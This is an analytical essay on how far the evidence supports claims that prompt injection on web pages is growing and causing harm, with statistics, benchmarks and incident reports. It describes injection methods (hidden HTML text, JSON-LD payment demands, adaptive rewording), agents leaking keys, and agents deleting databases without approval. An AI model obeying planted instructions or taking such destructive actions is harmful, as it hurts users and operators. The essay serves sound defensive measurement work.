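Injections don't occur independently, because one edit to a website can add or remove many at once. Suppose that 1,000 cases come in 100 groups of ten. The number of groups varies by about 10, or 10%, so the number of cases also varies by about 10%, or 100. If the cases were independent, their number would vary by only about 32. The 1,000 grouped cases therefore give an estimate only as precise as 100 independent cases would, and the interval for a 32% rise (a ratio of 1.32) widens from 1.22–1.43 to 1.02–1.71.

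For groups of different sizes, the calculation is

variance inflation = sum of the squared group sizes ÷ total number of cases

A single large group can have this effect. If 900 websites have one case each and one website has 100, the inflation is (900 × 1² + 100²) ÷ 1,000, or about 11.

Khodayari and colleagues' collection of 15,387 injections includes 1,262 with the same wording on one host. If each host's injections come and go together, the variance of the growth estimate is at least 103 times (1,262² / 15,387) what it would be for independent cases, so the collection carries no more information than about 150 independent cases. If the collection grew by 32%, the formula for independent cases would give an interval of 1.29 to 1.35 for the growth ratio, but the real interval would be at least as wide as 1.07 to 1.63.

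The number of independent cases can't exceed the number of groups. In the same collection, the nearest equivalent of Google's malicious category has at most 170 injections on at most 34 hosts. If we treated the 170 injections as independent, the interval for the growth ratio after a 32% rise would be 1.08 to 1.61, which suggests real growth. If we count hosts instead, a rise from 34 to 45 has an interval of 0.85 to 2.07, which includes 1 and so is consistent with no growth.

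Google may have found more cases than this, because it may have searched whole crawls while the academic team covered about half of one. But even if the count rose from 68 hosts to 90, the interval for the growth ratio would be 0.97 to 1.81, which includes 1, or no growth. Google also saw few injections aimed at data theft. So there is a serious possibility that the rise is due to chance, unless Google found malicious injections on many more websites than the academic team did.

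### Pages that appear in both scans

The formula also assumes that the two scans are independent of each other, but some of the same pages appear in both. This makes the comparison more precise, because an injection that stays in place adds one to each count and can't cause a difference between them. If *m* cases appear in both scans, the square root becomes

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 2*m*/(*ab*))

If 15 of the 25 earlier cases are still among the 33 later ones, the interval for the ratio of later to earlier cases narrows from 0.79–2.22 to 0.92–1.89. With the same 60% overlap, about 43 earlier cases would be enough to rule out no change, compared with 88 with no overlap.

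At most 64% of the addresses in November's crawl could have reappeared in February's, so the overlap for a typical page can't be much larger than that. Google could calculate the exact overlap for its malicious cases from its own records. Until it publishes more, we can't tell whether the precision gained from repeated pages makes up for the precision lost to clustering.

### Other explanations for the rise

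Even if the 32% rise wasn't due to chance, people may not have planted more malicious prompts. Google was right to rescan stored crawls, because they don't change and a team can run today's detector on last year's pages. If Google used the same phrases, the same version of Gemini and the same review standards for every crawl, changes in its methods can't explain the rise.

A change in the detector or the labelling between the two dates could easily produce apparent growth. Suppose the archive contains 2,000 malicious injections at both dates. A detector with 50% recall finds 1,000 of them, and one with 66% recall finds 1,320, so the measured growth is 32% even though the number of injections hasn't changed. A change in labelling could have the same effect, because a narrow category can grow by a third when reviewers move a small share of the other injections into it.

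Recall can also change while the detector stays the same. A detector might find every injection containing a popular phrase and miss all the others. If half of the 2,000 injections contain such a phrase in November and 66% do in February, the count again rises from 1,000 to 1,320. This could happen as people copy examples they find online. Rescanning with an identical detector doesn't control for this, because the wording of the injections has changed. If attackers instead move away from the popular phrases, the scan will underestimate growth.

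Rescanning also doesn't control for a change in the mix of pages. Khodayari and colleagues found that injection rates rise sharply among websites ranked below the 100,000 most popular. Job listings, web hosting and shopping sites had elevated rates even among some of the more popular websites. Suppose, with invented rates, that malicious injections occur on 110 of every billion pages on injection-prone sites and on 10 of every billion elsewhere. If those rates stay the same but injection-prone sites make up 15% of the pages in one crawl and 23% in the next, the overall rate rises from 25 to 33 per billion, again a 32% increase.

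Such a shift could come from the crawler's settings. Paris and colleagues, who work at the foundation that runs Common Crawl, say these include a limit on pages per host and a threshold for how well linked a site must be. They argue that the settings mainly affect the changing part of the archive and affect its persistent core less. Google could therefore check this explanation by recalculating the growth for hosts that appear in both crawls. The result would exclude newly created websites, but a large difference from 32% would show that the mix of hosts mattered.

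A single large website could also cause the whole rise, as in the example of the shop that moved an injection into its footer. Rescanning the archive would give the correct number of extra pages but wouldn't reveal that they share an owner. Google could count hosts instead of pages, or leave out each host in turn and report how much the growth rate changes.

Several distortions, each too small to look alarming, can also combine. If recall, labelling and the mix of pages each raise the count by about 10%, the total rises by about 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1). Any of them could also lower the count, and if their combined effect was to lower it, the true growth was higher than 32%.

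### Why the figure can't predict later growth

If malicious injections grew by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year, because 1.32 multiplied by itself four times is 3.04. They would double in about seven and a half months:

doubling time = 3 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.32 = 7.5 months

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the same percentage growth continues. Two measurements can't establish this, because they fit many different growth patterns. Starting from 100 injections, growth of 32% every three months gives 304 after a year and 922 after two. If people instead add 32 injections every three months, the totals are 228 and 356. If the rise was a single jump, the total is 132 in both years.

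Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. For counts of 100 and 132, the interval of 1.02 to 1.71 per quarter becomes about 1.07 to 8.6 per year. For counts of 25 and 33, the yearly ratio could be between 0.38 and 24, which means the data fit anything from a fall of more than half to a 24-fold increase.

Google called the rise an "upward trend" but didn't publish a doubling time. Counts from the snapshots in between would help test whether there was a steady trend. For example, counts of 100, 110, 121 and 132 would fit steady growth much better than counts of 100, 98, 103 and 132. Google looked at multiple versions of the archive, so it may already have these counts.

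### What the 32% does support

The 32% figure means that Google's pipeline classified more text as malicious in February's archive than in November's, or at least more per page. This fits a real increase in malicious injections better than a large fall, but it gives only a rough idea of the size of any increase.

The 32% also covers only malicious injections, so it is very weak evidence about prompt injection in general. Other kinds of injection could have multiplied or declined over the same three months without changing Google's figure. Khodayari and colleagues wrote that Google's rise indicates that injections on web pages may have become more common since their own scan of October 2025. In their collection, however, the nearest equivalent to Google's malicious category makes up about 1% of injections, so a 32% rise in that category would increase the total by about 0.35%.

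### A precedent from data breaches

The security company Symantec published an earlier set of dramatic growth figures, reporting that the number of data breaches rose by 62% from 2012 to 2013 and the number of exposed records by 493%. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested whether such figures reflected a trend.

A study of 2,253 publicly reported US data breaches from 2005 to 2015 compared models of their size and daily number. For each measure, it fitted one model with no change over time and others that could follow a rising, falling or curved path. More complicated curves always fit past data more closely, so the comparison penalised each model for every extra parameter. The model without a trend came out best for both size and daily number, and also when the analysis included only breaches of at least 500,000 records.

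The daily number of breaches varied more than it would if breaches occurred independently at a constant rate. Edwards and colleagues therefore used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation. Injection counts would need similar treatment because injections cluster on certain websites.

The number of exposed records was far more erratic, because one breach can outweigh hundreds of others. Symantec's total included a breach first reported at 200 million records and later corrected to 3.1 million, which reduced the rise from 493% to 282%. In simulations with no trend, the number of records still rose by 282% in 17.6% of year-to-year changes. A count of pages with injections has the same problem, since one website can supply a large part of the total.

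Edwards and colleagues also reported that the number of breaches rose by 62% in 14% of the simulated changes. This is hard to reconcile with their estimated average of about 0.56 breaches a day, or 206 a year. With the daily variation they describe, and if the days are independent, the yearly total should vary by only about 16, so a 62% rise would almost never happen by chance. The simulated record totals are therefore a safer example of a false trend than the simulated breach counts.

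The study's main conclusion comes from fitting models to ten years of data, so it doesn't depend on either simulation. It also doesn't rule out a trend in prompt injection, since a new technique may well grow quickly at first. But the study could test for a trend only because it had a long series of dated cases, and Google has published a single percentage.

### Other published growth figures

Some published growth figures are much larger than 32%, but they count different things. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs programs in which organisations pay researchers to report security flaws, announced a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection. In the same year, the number of customer programs that covered AI systems rose by 270%, to 1,121. Reports therefore grew 6.4-fold and programs 3.7-fold, so reports per program rose by about 73% (6.4 / 3.7 ≈ 1.73).

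Even the 73% doesn't measure growth in attacks, because a report means that a researcher, working with an organisation's permission, found a way to make its AI system follow injected instructions. The number of reports can rise because more products have this weakness, more researchers look for it, or researchers have better tools. In the same announcement, HackerOne said that 70% of the researchers it surveyed used AI tools in their work. HackerOne's figures also cover an earlier period than Google's, from July 2024 to June 2025 according to HEAL Security's *HackerOne Paid $81 In Bug Bounty With Emergence of Bionic Hackers*.

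HackerOne's next figures illustrate the danger of extrapolating a growth rate. In 2025 the company announced a 210% rise in reports of AI vulnerabilities of all kinds. Its *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) gives a rise of 222% over two years. If both reports count the same thing and the two years start with the one covered earlier, reports rose to 3.10 times their original number in the first year and 3.22 times by the end of the second, so the second year's growth was about 4%. Extrapolating the 210% rise for another year would have predicted 9.6 times the original number. HackerOne may have changed its definitions between the reports, which makes the 4%, and any other trend drawn from the two figures, uncertain.

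Other vendors report how much a share has grown without giving the share itself. In Business Standard's interview *Security will become a prerequisite for scaling AI*, the head of the security company Indusface said that it had tracked 3,227 zero-days (flaws that attackers could exploit before a fix exists) between January and June, and that the proportion targeting AI applications had tripled within six months. He gave neither the starting nor the final proportion, so the rise could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The figure also covers all flaws in AI applications, with no separate number for prompt injection.

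Some growth figures that appear alongside warnings about prompt injection measure something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* covers a report by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic. Akamai recorded a 300% increase in bot traffic and a 113% increase in daily attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The article also describes how attackers can use indirect prompt injection against AI agents, but it gives no growth rate for these attacks. Bot traffic includes many automated visitors unrelated to prompt injection.

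A large share in one scan doesn't show growth either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools and data, and in 26% of the flagged agent skills. These are shares of components that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how common injections are among all components. Ox Security could measure growth by repeating the scan with the same rules and publishing the number of components of each type.

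Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Google's scan. The closest later data come from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which dates each injection that Perplexity's browser agent encountered over about a year. But its sampling makes growth hard to measure. The team kept at most 3,000 pages a day that matched its text patterns, so any increase beyond that number does not appear in this part of the sample. It kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier flagged, but that number depends on how many people used the agent and which websites they visited. Calculating a growth rate would require dividing each month's flagged pages by all the pages the agent read that month.

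### Running one frozen detector on every past crawl

A team could produce a much better estimate from data that already exist. Common Crawl has published more than 90 archives since 2013, and researchers can search old ones as easily as new ones. The team would first freeze the detector by fixing the list of phrases, the version of the language model, the model's instructions and the rules for reviewers. It would then run the detector on every crawl since before the attack became widely known, and hide the dates of the results from reviewers.

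The team can freeze the model only if it can keep a copy, as it can with a model that anyone can download. A company may change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service, and then nobody could rerun the scan in the same way. The phrase search is easy to preserve because it needs only a list and a standard algorithm.

For each crawl, the team should publish:

- the number of pages and hosts searched
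- the number of malicious injections, with the pages and hosts on which they appeared
- the same counts for every other category, including the matches that reviewers rejected
- the number of cases that were also present in the previous crawl.

Outsiders could use these figures to calculate growth per page or per host and to see whether one website caused a jump. The rejected matches would show how much of the change in raw detections came from articles about prompt injection.

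The team could calculate the interval by resampling hosts. They would draw hosts at random from the full list, allowing repeats, until the sample had as many hosts as the list. They would then calculate the growth rate from all of the sampled hosts' injections at both dates, and repeat the process several thousand times. The interval would span the middle 95% of the resulting growth rates. Because each host's injections stay together, this method accounts for clustering and for injections that appear in both crawls.

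A longer series of crawls would also give a more precise estimate of growth. Suppose there is no growth and each monthly crawl contains about 100 independent cases. Two crawls three months apart would give an interval for the quarterly ratio of about 0.76 to 1.32. Fitting a steady trend to twelve monthly crawls would narrow the interval to about 0.95 to 1.05. The improvement would be smaller in practice because neighbouring crawls share pages and injections cluster. The team could also see whether growth was steady.

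A frozen detector gradually becomes outdated because it misses wordings that became common after its phrases were chosen. If attackers abandon the old phrases, its count will fall even while attacks increase. The solution is to build an updated detector every year or so and run it on all the old crawls too. Each detector then produces a complete series, so the team never has to compare an old detector's count for November with a new detector's count for February. If the two series diverge in the later months, the difference shows how much recent growth comes from wordings that the older detector misses.

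## From planted text to actual harm

Even an exact growth rate for malicious injections wouldn't show whether the damage they do is growing, because planting is only the first step of an attack. The expected damage over a month is roughly the product of five factors:

expected harm = injections × visits per injection × compliance rate × share with permission × loss per success

Visits are the number of times AI systems read an injection during the month. The compliance rate is the share of those readings in which the model follows the injection. The share with permission is the fraction of complying systems that can carry out the action, for example because they have access to a payment account. The loss is the average damage from each successful injection.

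All the values in this table are invented:

| | Starting month | 32% more injections | No new injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 100 | 132 | 100 |
| Visits per injection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Compliance rate | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Share with permission | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 132 | 600 |
| Loss per success | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Harm per month | $10,000 | $6,600 | $30,000 |

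In the middle column, injections rise by 32%, but harm falls by 34% because developers have released models that follow injections half as often. In the last column, the number of injections stays the same, but harm triples because people use AI agents twice as much and let more of them make payments. A 32% rise in injections increases harm unless the product of the other four factors falls by more than 24% (1 − 1/1.32).

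The last column is realistic because an injection stays in place after a system reads it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, points out that an attacker has to poison a shared page or document only once, and the text can then trigger repeatedly in different agents. However, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, notes that the attacker can't control whether or when an agent reads the text.

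Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the factors may be related. Suppose AI systems visit a page with a joke injection 1,900 times and obey it 1% of the time, and visit a page with a scam injection 100 times and obey it 5% of the time. The injections succeed 19 + 5 = 24 times. The two pages average 1,000 visits and 3% compliance, so multiplying the averages gives 2 × 1,000 × 3% = 60. With good data, researchers would calculate the harm for each injection and add up the results.

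### How often models obeyed injections from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models followed injections from their own collection. They picked one page for each distinct injection and drew 100 of these pages at random. They then asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and read every response. In 81 runs (1.6%), the model followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

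The plain-text format contains only the page's words. The HTML format keeps the markup, scripts and comments, and the raw response adds the HTTP headers. The fourth format is a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and it preserves information about the page's structure.

| Page format | Model complied | Run failed | Complied, excluding failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
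| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to how most website owners hide their injections. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is in a comment or has a style that makes it invisible. Plain text removes these clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence on the page. The snapshots are much shorter than the HTML but led to the same compliance rate, which counts against the alternative explanation that injections get lost in HTML because of its length.

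The failed runs don't show that the models resisted the injections. Many pages in HTML or raw form exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so the model failed to produce a usable answer. The same model might follow the injection if surrounding software shortened the page. Excluding the failures changes the rates only slightly, but even the rates in the last column may be too low, because small models were both the most sensitive to long inputs and the most likely to follow injections.

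On plain text, the three small models complied in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. In the other three formats, small models accounted for about 26 of the roughly 30 successful injections. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in only 5 of 800 runs. They pointed out the injection in 201 and failed in 31, so in at least 563 runs (70%) they neither obeyed the injection nor mentioned it. In six runs, a model identified the injection but complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

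### What the summarising test can't measure

The 3.9% is a poor estimate for malicious injections, because the sample probably contained very few. Data exfiltration and command injection make up at most 1.1% of the whole collection, so a sample with the same mix would include at most about one such case in 100. Removing duplicates may have changed the mix, but most of the sample must still have been requests for things such as random numbers, stories and praise. A model that follows such requests may well refuse to send someone a password.

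The 3.9% compliance rate in the plain-text runs may be too low for some injections. About half of the injections in the collection are in HTTP headers, which only the raw response includes. If the sample contained header injections, the models didn't receive them in the plain-text runs, and the compliance rate for the injections they did receive was higher than 3.9%.

A summariser also can't do much except write. An agent reads a page, chooses an action, reads the result and continues, so an injection can change what it does even if its final answer looks normal. But the agent's operating instructions, restrictions on its tools, or a request for the user's approval may stop an action the model would otherwise take. Khodayari and colleagues accept that agents could be more or less susceptible than their figures suggest. They measured the effect on the model's output and didn't test whether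 it would carry over into later actions.

### Tests with attacks written to succeed

Researchers who write their own attacks get much higher success rates. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models in agent tasks, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average as judged by a language model, and in 15.4% as judged by fixed rules. GPT-5.4 followed 12.6% of the attacks, as judged by the language model. In the web-page experiment, attacks succeeded only five times against the two closed-source models combined, so GPT-5.4 complied in at most 5 of 400 runs (1.3%). It was therefore at least about ten times as likely to comply in the agent benchmark.

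A small open model shows a similar gap. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents, which organisations use to show that they meet rules. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.5% of the time. The web-page experiment also included Llama among its three small models, which together followed 24 plain-text injections. Llama's rate there was at most 24%, which assumes it followed all 24. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), another small model, Qwen3-4B, followed 25% of 600 injections placed in simulated results from a knowledge base.

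Whether an injection succeeds depends as much on the type of attack as on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average attack success rate in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, 10.7%. It followed none of the override attacks and no more than 5% of three other types, so most of the successes must have come from the remaining types. GPT-4o followed 30% of the overrides but all of the attacks meant to falsify a document. Since nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are overrides, a test that used only overrides could make a model like Claude Sonnet 5 look almost immune.

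The compliance rate also doesn't reliably fall when developers release new models. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks, while the smaller GPT-5-Nano followed only 8.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed 8.4%, but its score on the users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. An injection can evidently do damage even when the agent doesn't follow it, by distracting the agent from its work, and the compliance rate doesn't measure that damage.

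Small tests can't establish that a model is safe. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku obeyed none of the 20 injections tested at each of five stages of an agent's work, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed 12 of 20 at the first stage. The 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 20 extends to 16.1%. If we pool the five stages and treat the runs as independent, the upper limit for 0 out of 100 is 3.7%. At that rate, systems that read a million injections would obey 37,000.

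None of these figures measures how well a model resists an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording until an injection works. A model can resist nearly every injection now on the web and still be vulnerable to such an attacker. Suppose each new wording has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker can then plant only the successful wording, which may work far more than 1% of the time.

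The compliance rate for text that people have actually planted, weighted by how often systems read it, is the better basis for estimating current harm. Tests with adaptive attackers are more useful for judging what could happen if capable criminals took up the technique. Some developers commission such tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, includes evaluations by the security company Gray Swan, one of which is a public bug-bounty challenge for indirect prompt injection. The report's most prominent safety figure, that the Beam model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, does not measure resistance to prompt injection, because an injected request, such as one to forward a document, can look harmless.

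### Evidence of harm outside tests

To show that an injection worked, an investigator needs records showing that an AI system read it and then took an action that the injection requested and the user hadn't. To show a loss, the investigator also needs evidence of the consequences, such as a payment or the use of a stolen password. A web scan provides none of this evidence.

A large, well-documented loss came from an attacker who gave an agent instructions directly. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an incident at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An attacker found an exposed control page for one of METR's agents, prompted the agent to reveal the key to METR's account with a model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated the value of the model usage at about $600,000. The weeks of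 use are strong evidence that the agent did disclose the key. Because the attacker didn't need to plant text on a web page, the incident shows how large the loss can be when an agent follows malicious instructions, but it isn't evidence of how often indirect injections succeed.

It also shows how much the last factor, loss per success, can vary. At the $50 per success in the invented example, it would take 12,000 successful attacks to match this one theft. Google found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, so the value of such thefts may also be rising.

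Developer tools are a promising route for attackers because coding agents often have broad permissions. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for the AI agent running it. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked the agent for information including the computer's login name, the project's code repository address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud confirmed sending such prompts, called them a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop.

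The delivery of this prompt is unusually well documented. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which suggests that the prompt came from the service itself rather than from a tampered tool. The prompt came back only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string, so an ordinary web crawler would not have recorded it. But the developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that his agent or any other did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

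The criminal group TeamPCP aimed injections at AI coding assistants and security scanners, but it is also unclear whether these injections caused harm, because the malicious code around them could do damage whether or not an AI system misjudged it. A scanner that approved the code with the injection but rejected the same code without it would be better evidence.

The public evidence for web pages is weaker still. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, and neither it nor Forcepoint reported that any agent had sent the $5,000 requested through PayPal. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani argues that the exact amount, link and steps show that the injection's author meant it for immediate use. That may be right about intent, but showing that an agent sent the money would require the account's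 payment records.

Security researchers have shown that indirect injections can work on products in everyday use. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack by Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, in which a malicious email could make ChatGPT leak data from connected services such as Gmail. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT for help with the inbox. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not whether a criminal ever used it. Whether a product follows an injected instruction can also change quickly. After the fix, the same email would no longer work, even if thousands of copies remained in inboxes.

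Damage by an agent doesn't prove that there was an injection. The Russian news agency РИАМО reports in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* that the security company Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies, and in 188 cases a company's own AI agents had caused harm without a break-in or a malicious employee. Cyera recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. In April 2026, for example, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a working database and its backups within seconds. An investigator who finds an empty database and an injection on a page the agent had visited would still need the agent's logs to connect the two.

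Cyera also found that the agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask before running dangerous commands. It estimated that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. The same rule would limit the damage from injections, regardless of how many were planted.

Successful injections may go unnoticed more often than other attacks. An ad that gets past a checker looks like any other approved ad, and a user can't easily tell that an assistant's recommendation came from a hidden line on a web page. An injection can also change what an assistant stores in its memory and influence a purchase weeks later. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen credentials for ordinary security tools to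 find, but that attackers aren't using the method widely yet. The shortage of confirmed cases therefore doesn't rule out undetected harm, but it doesn't support claims of widespread harm either.

### How often AI systems read planted text

The number of visits has the least published data of any factor. General figures for bot traffic, such as Akamai's, don't help much because they don't show which pages the bots visited or whether a language model read those pages.

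Chen and colleagues identified roughly 58,000 pages with injections in the records of Perplexity's browser agent. Spread over a year, that is about 160 a day, so AI systems clearly do read planted text in everyday use. But the count covers only one product, and we can't turn it into a rate without the total number of pages the agent read.

AI companies could publish that rate without revealing what any user read. For each month, they would need to report how many pages their agents opened, how many contained a confirmed injection of each type, and in how many cases the injected text reached the model. The last number matters because visiting a page doesn't expose the model to hidden text if software strips it out first. As with web scans, the companies would have to recheck a stored sample from earlier months whenever they changed the detector.

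Website owners could measure compliance in the field with a harmless honeypot, such as the one with a sum for agents to solve. The owner can use the server log to count how many known AI agents opened the original page and how many sent the right answer. If, hypothetically, 2,000 agents opened the page and 30 answered correctly, the compliance rate would be 1.5%. The sum helps exclude simple crawlers, which may follow the link but won't do the arithmetic. The method still misses agents that look like ordinary browsers when they open the page, and if some of those answer the sum, the calculated rate will be too high.

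## How threat intelligence decides that an attack is operational

Companies and agencies publish threat intelligence, analysis of what attackers are doing, to help others choose defences. Analysts rarely have the payment records or agent logs that would confirm a victim, so they have to judge from weaker evidence whether an attack is operational, meaning that attackers use it as a working method to reach real goals. In spring 2026, Unit 42 wrote that prompt injection was "being actively weaponized", while Google wrote that attackers were experimenting with it.

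### Levels of evidence

We can sort the evidence that attackers have adopted a technique into six levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published demonstration | The technique can work | Whether any attacker uses it |
| Planted experiments | People are trying it on live systems | Whether they mean harm |
| Reused tooling or tools for sale | Someone has made it easier to repeat | Whether anyone uses the tools against a victim |
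| Campaign tied to an actor | A person or group is pursuing a goal with it | Whether it works |
| Confirmed victim | An AI system obeyed and someone suffered harm | Whether it works often enough to be worth the effort |
| Repeated profit | Attackers gain from it again and again | How far it will spread |

Threat intelligence analysts call a technique operational when attackers make it a regular part of their campaigns. A criminal group that builds prompt injections into its regular attacks meets this standard even if the injections often fail. An analyst can therefore correctly call prompt injection operational without evidence that it has caused harm.

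Attackers don't have to pass through every level. A group can write its own injections instead of buying a tool, and a tool can be on sale for months without anyone buying it.

### How existing standards draw the line

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It labels techniques by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and a "realized" one has been used by a threat actor in a real incident. Planted experiments fit this scheme badly because they are on live websites but may never lead to an incident. A single incident is enough for the highest label, so the label can't show whether attackers have used a technique once or use it every day.

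The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which federal agencies must fix by set dates. CISA adds a flaw if it has an identifier in the public CVE list of software flaws, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy exists. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot, but scanning for the flaw, researching it or publishing a proof of concept does not.

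CISA therefore requires an attempted attack on an actual system, but not a confirmed loss. By analogy, a malicious injection would count only after an AI agent had read it, whether or not the agent obeyed. CISA's catalogue could list a flaw in one AI product, but not indirect prompt injection in general, which affects many products and has no complete remedy.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to separate what they have observed from what they assume or conclude. It also assigns numerical ranges to words of likelihood, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

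An analyst following the directive could report as an observation that the web page contains instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. She might then judge it likely that the page's author wanted the money, and explain separately that her confidence is low because nobody has identified the author. She would have no basis for claiming that an agent had paid. None of the companies that reported on planted injections in 2026 attached a likelihood or a confidence level to its verdict in this way.

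### "Weaponized" and "experimenting"

The conclusions Unit 42 and Google reached in the spring contradict each other less than they seem to, because attackers can use a technique in earnest in a few places without using it at scale. Unit 42 compared its findings with earlier work, which consisted mostly of demonstrations and low-impact cases such as "hire me" lines in CVs, so one real scam page was enough to show a change. Google asked how far attackers had adopted the technique, and concluded that they weren't yet using the published methods at scale.

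Unit 42's wording also varies within its report. Unit 42 describes active weaponization in the summary but describes attackers as "already experimenting" in the conclusion. One heading announces the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, although Unit 42 acknowledges in the text below it that nobody has confirmed a success. The summary attributes the attacks to malicious websites, but the 12 cases include Bailey's blog and a job seeker's personal site.

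The scam page aimed at AI ad reviewers is much better evidence than those two cases, because its operator was trying to sell something under false pretences. The operator also numbered the hiding methods in the page's code, starting with "Layer 1", which suggests they were working through a list in the hope that one method would succeed.

### Forcepoint's ten cases

Sewani at Forcepoint examined ten injections on live websites and concluded, as Unit 42 had, that attackers are actively weaponizing the technique. About half of the ten could support that conclusion. One contains the PayPal instructions, another directs agents to a donation link, a third would delete a folder, and a fourth contains a request for a secret key.

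Several others are hard to see as attacks, and Infosecurity Magazine called them fairly innocuous. Hidden text on one website tells AI systems not to answer questions about the page and asks for a poem about corn. On another, the author wants AI summaries to credit him, recommend his consulting work and repeat the word "cows". A third site's injection is meant to make AI systems refuse to respond, and the source code labels it "AI funnies". Sewani suggests the label is a disguise in case someone inspects the code, but it may just be a joke.

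Even some of the more threatening cases have innocent explanations. The request for a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The deletion command names one folder, so it would do nothing on a computer without it. Another injection directs agents to an administration page whose address appears to be on the same website. The site's owner wouldn't need an agent to open that page, so the injection may be a honeypot.

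Sewani also concluded that injections shared across several domains suggest organised tooling. His main evidence is one injection that he thought was a template used by several actors, possibly to test which AI systems are vulnerable before sending them something worse. He didn't list the other sites with this wording or say how many there were. Site owners may have copied the line from one another, so the evidence for organised tooling is weak.

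### Zscaler's payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides better evidence of a campaign. The security company found a website posing as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The site's author filled it with search terms so that coding agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text tells an agent that it can fix an error only by buying a $3 developer key, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. If the agent pays in ether, a script generates a fake key.

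The same demand appears in the page's JSON-LD, a block of structured data that describes the page to search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. The site also shows the payment options to human visitors, so the scam can make money even if no agent pays.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the other sites use pretexts such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. One of the ten is the running-shoe page that Unit 42 reported in March. On its own, that page could have been one person's test of shopping agents. Ten sites with different pretexts look much more like a campaign, though a researcher comparing pretexts could build a similar set, and Zscaler did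 not identify the account's owner.

The cryptocurrency option offers a rare chance to look for victims because anyone can inspect payments to an Ethereum wallet. SC Media reported that the wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requests. Zscaler thinks the larger payments may come from earlier attacks. There was therefore no sign that any agent had paid in cryptocurrency, though outsiders would not be able to see card payments.

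Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the small sums may be deliberate, because they avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. They also make it harder to earn much, since at $3 each an attacker needs 10,000 payments to take in $30,000. If 1% of visiting agents that could pay did so, the attacker would need a million such visits.

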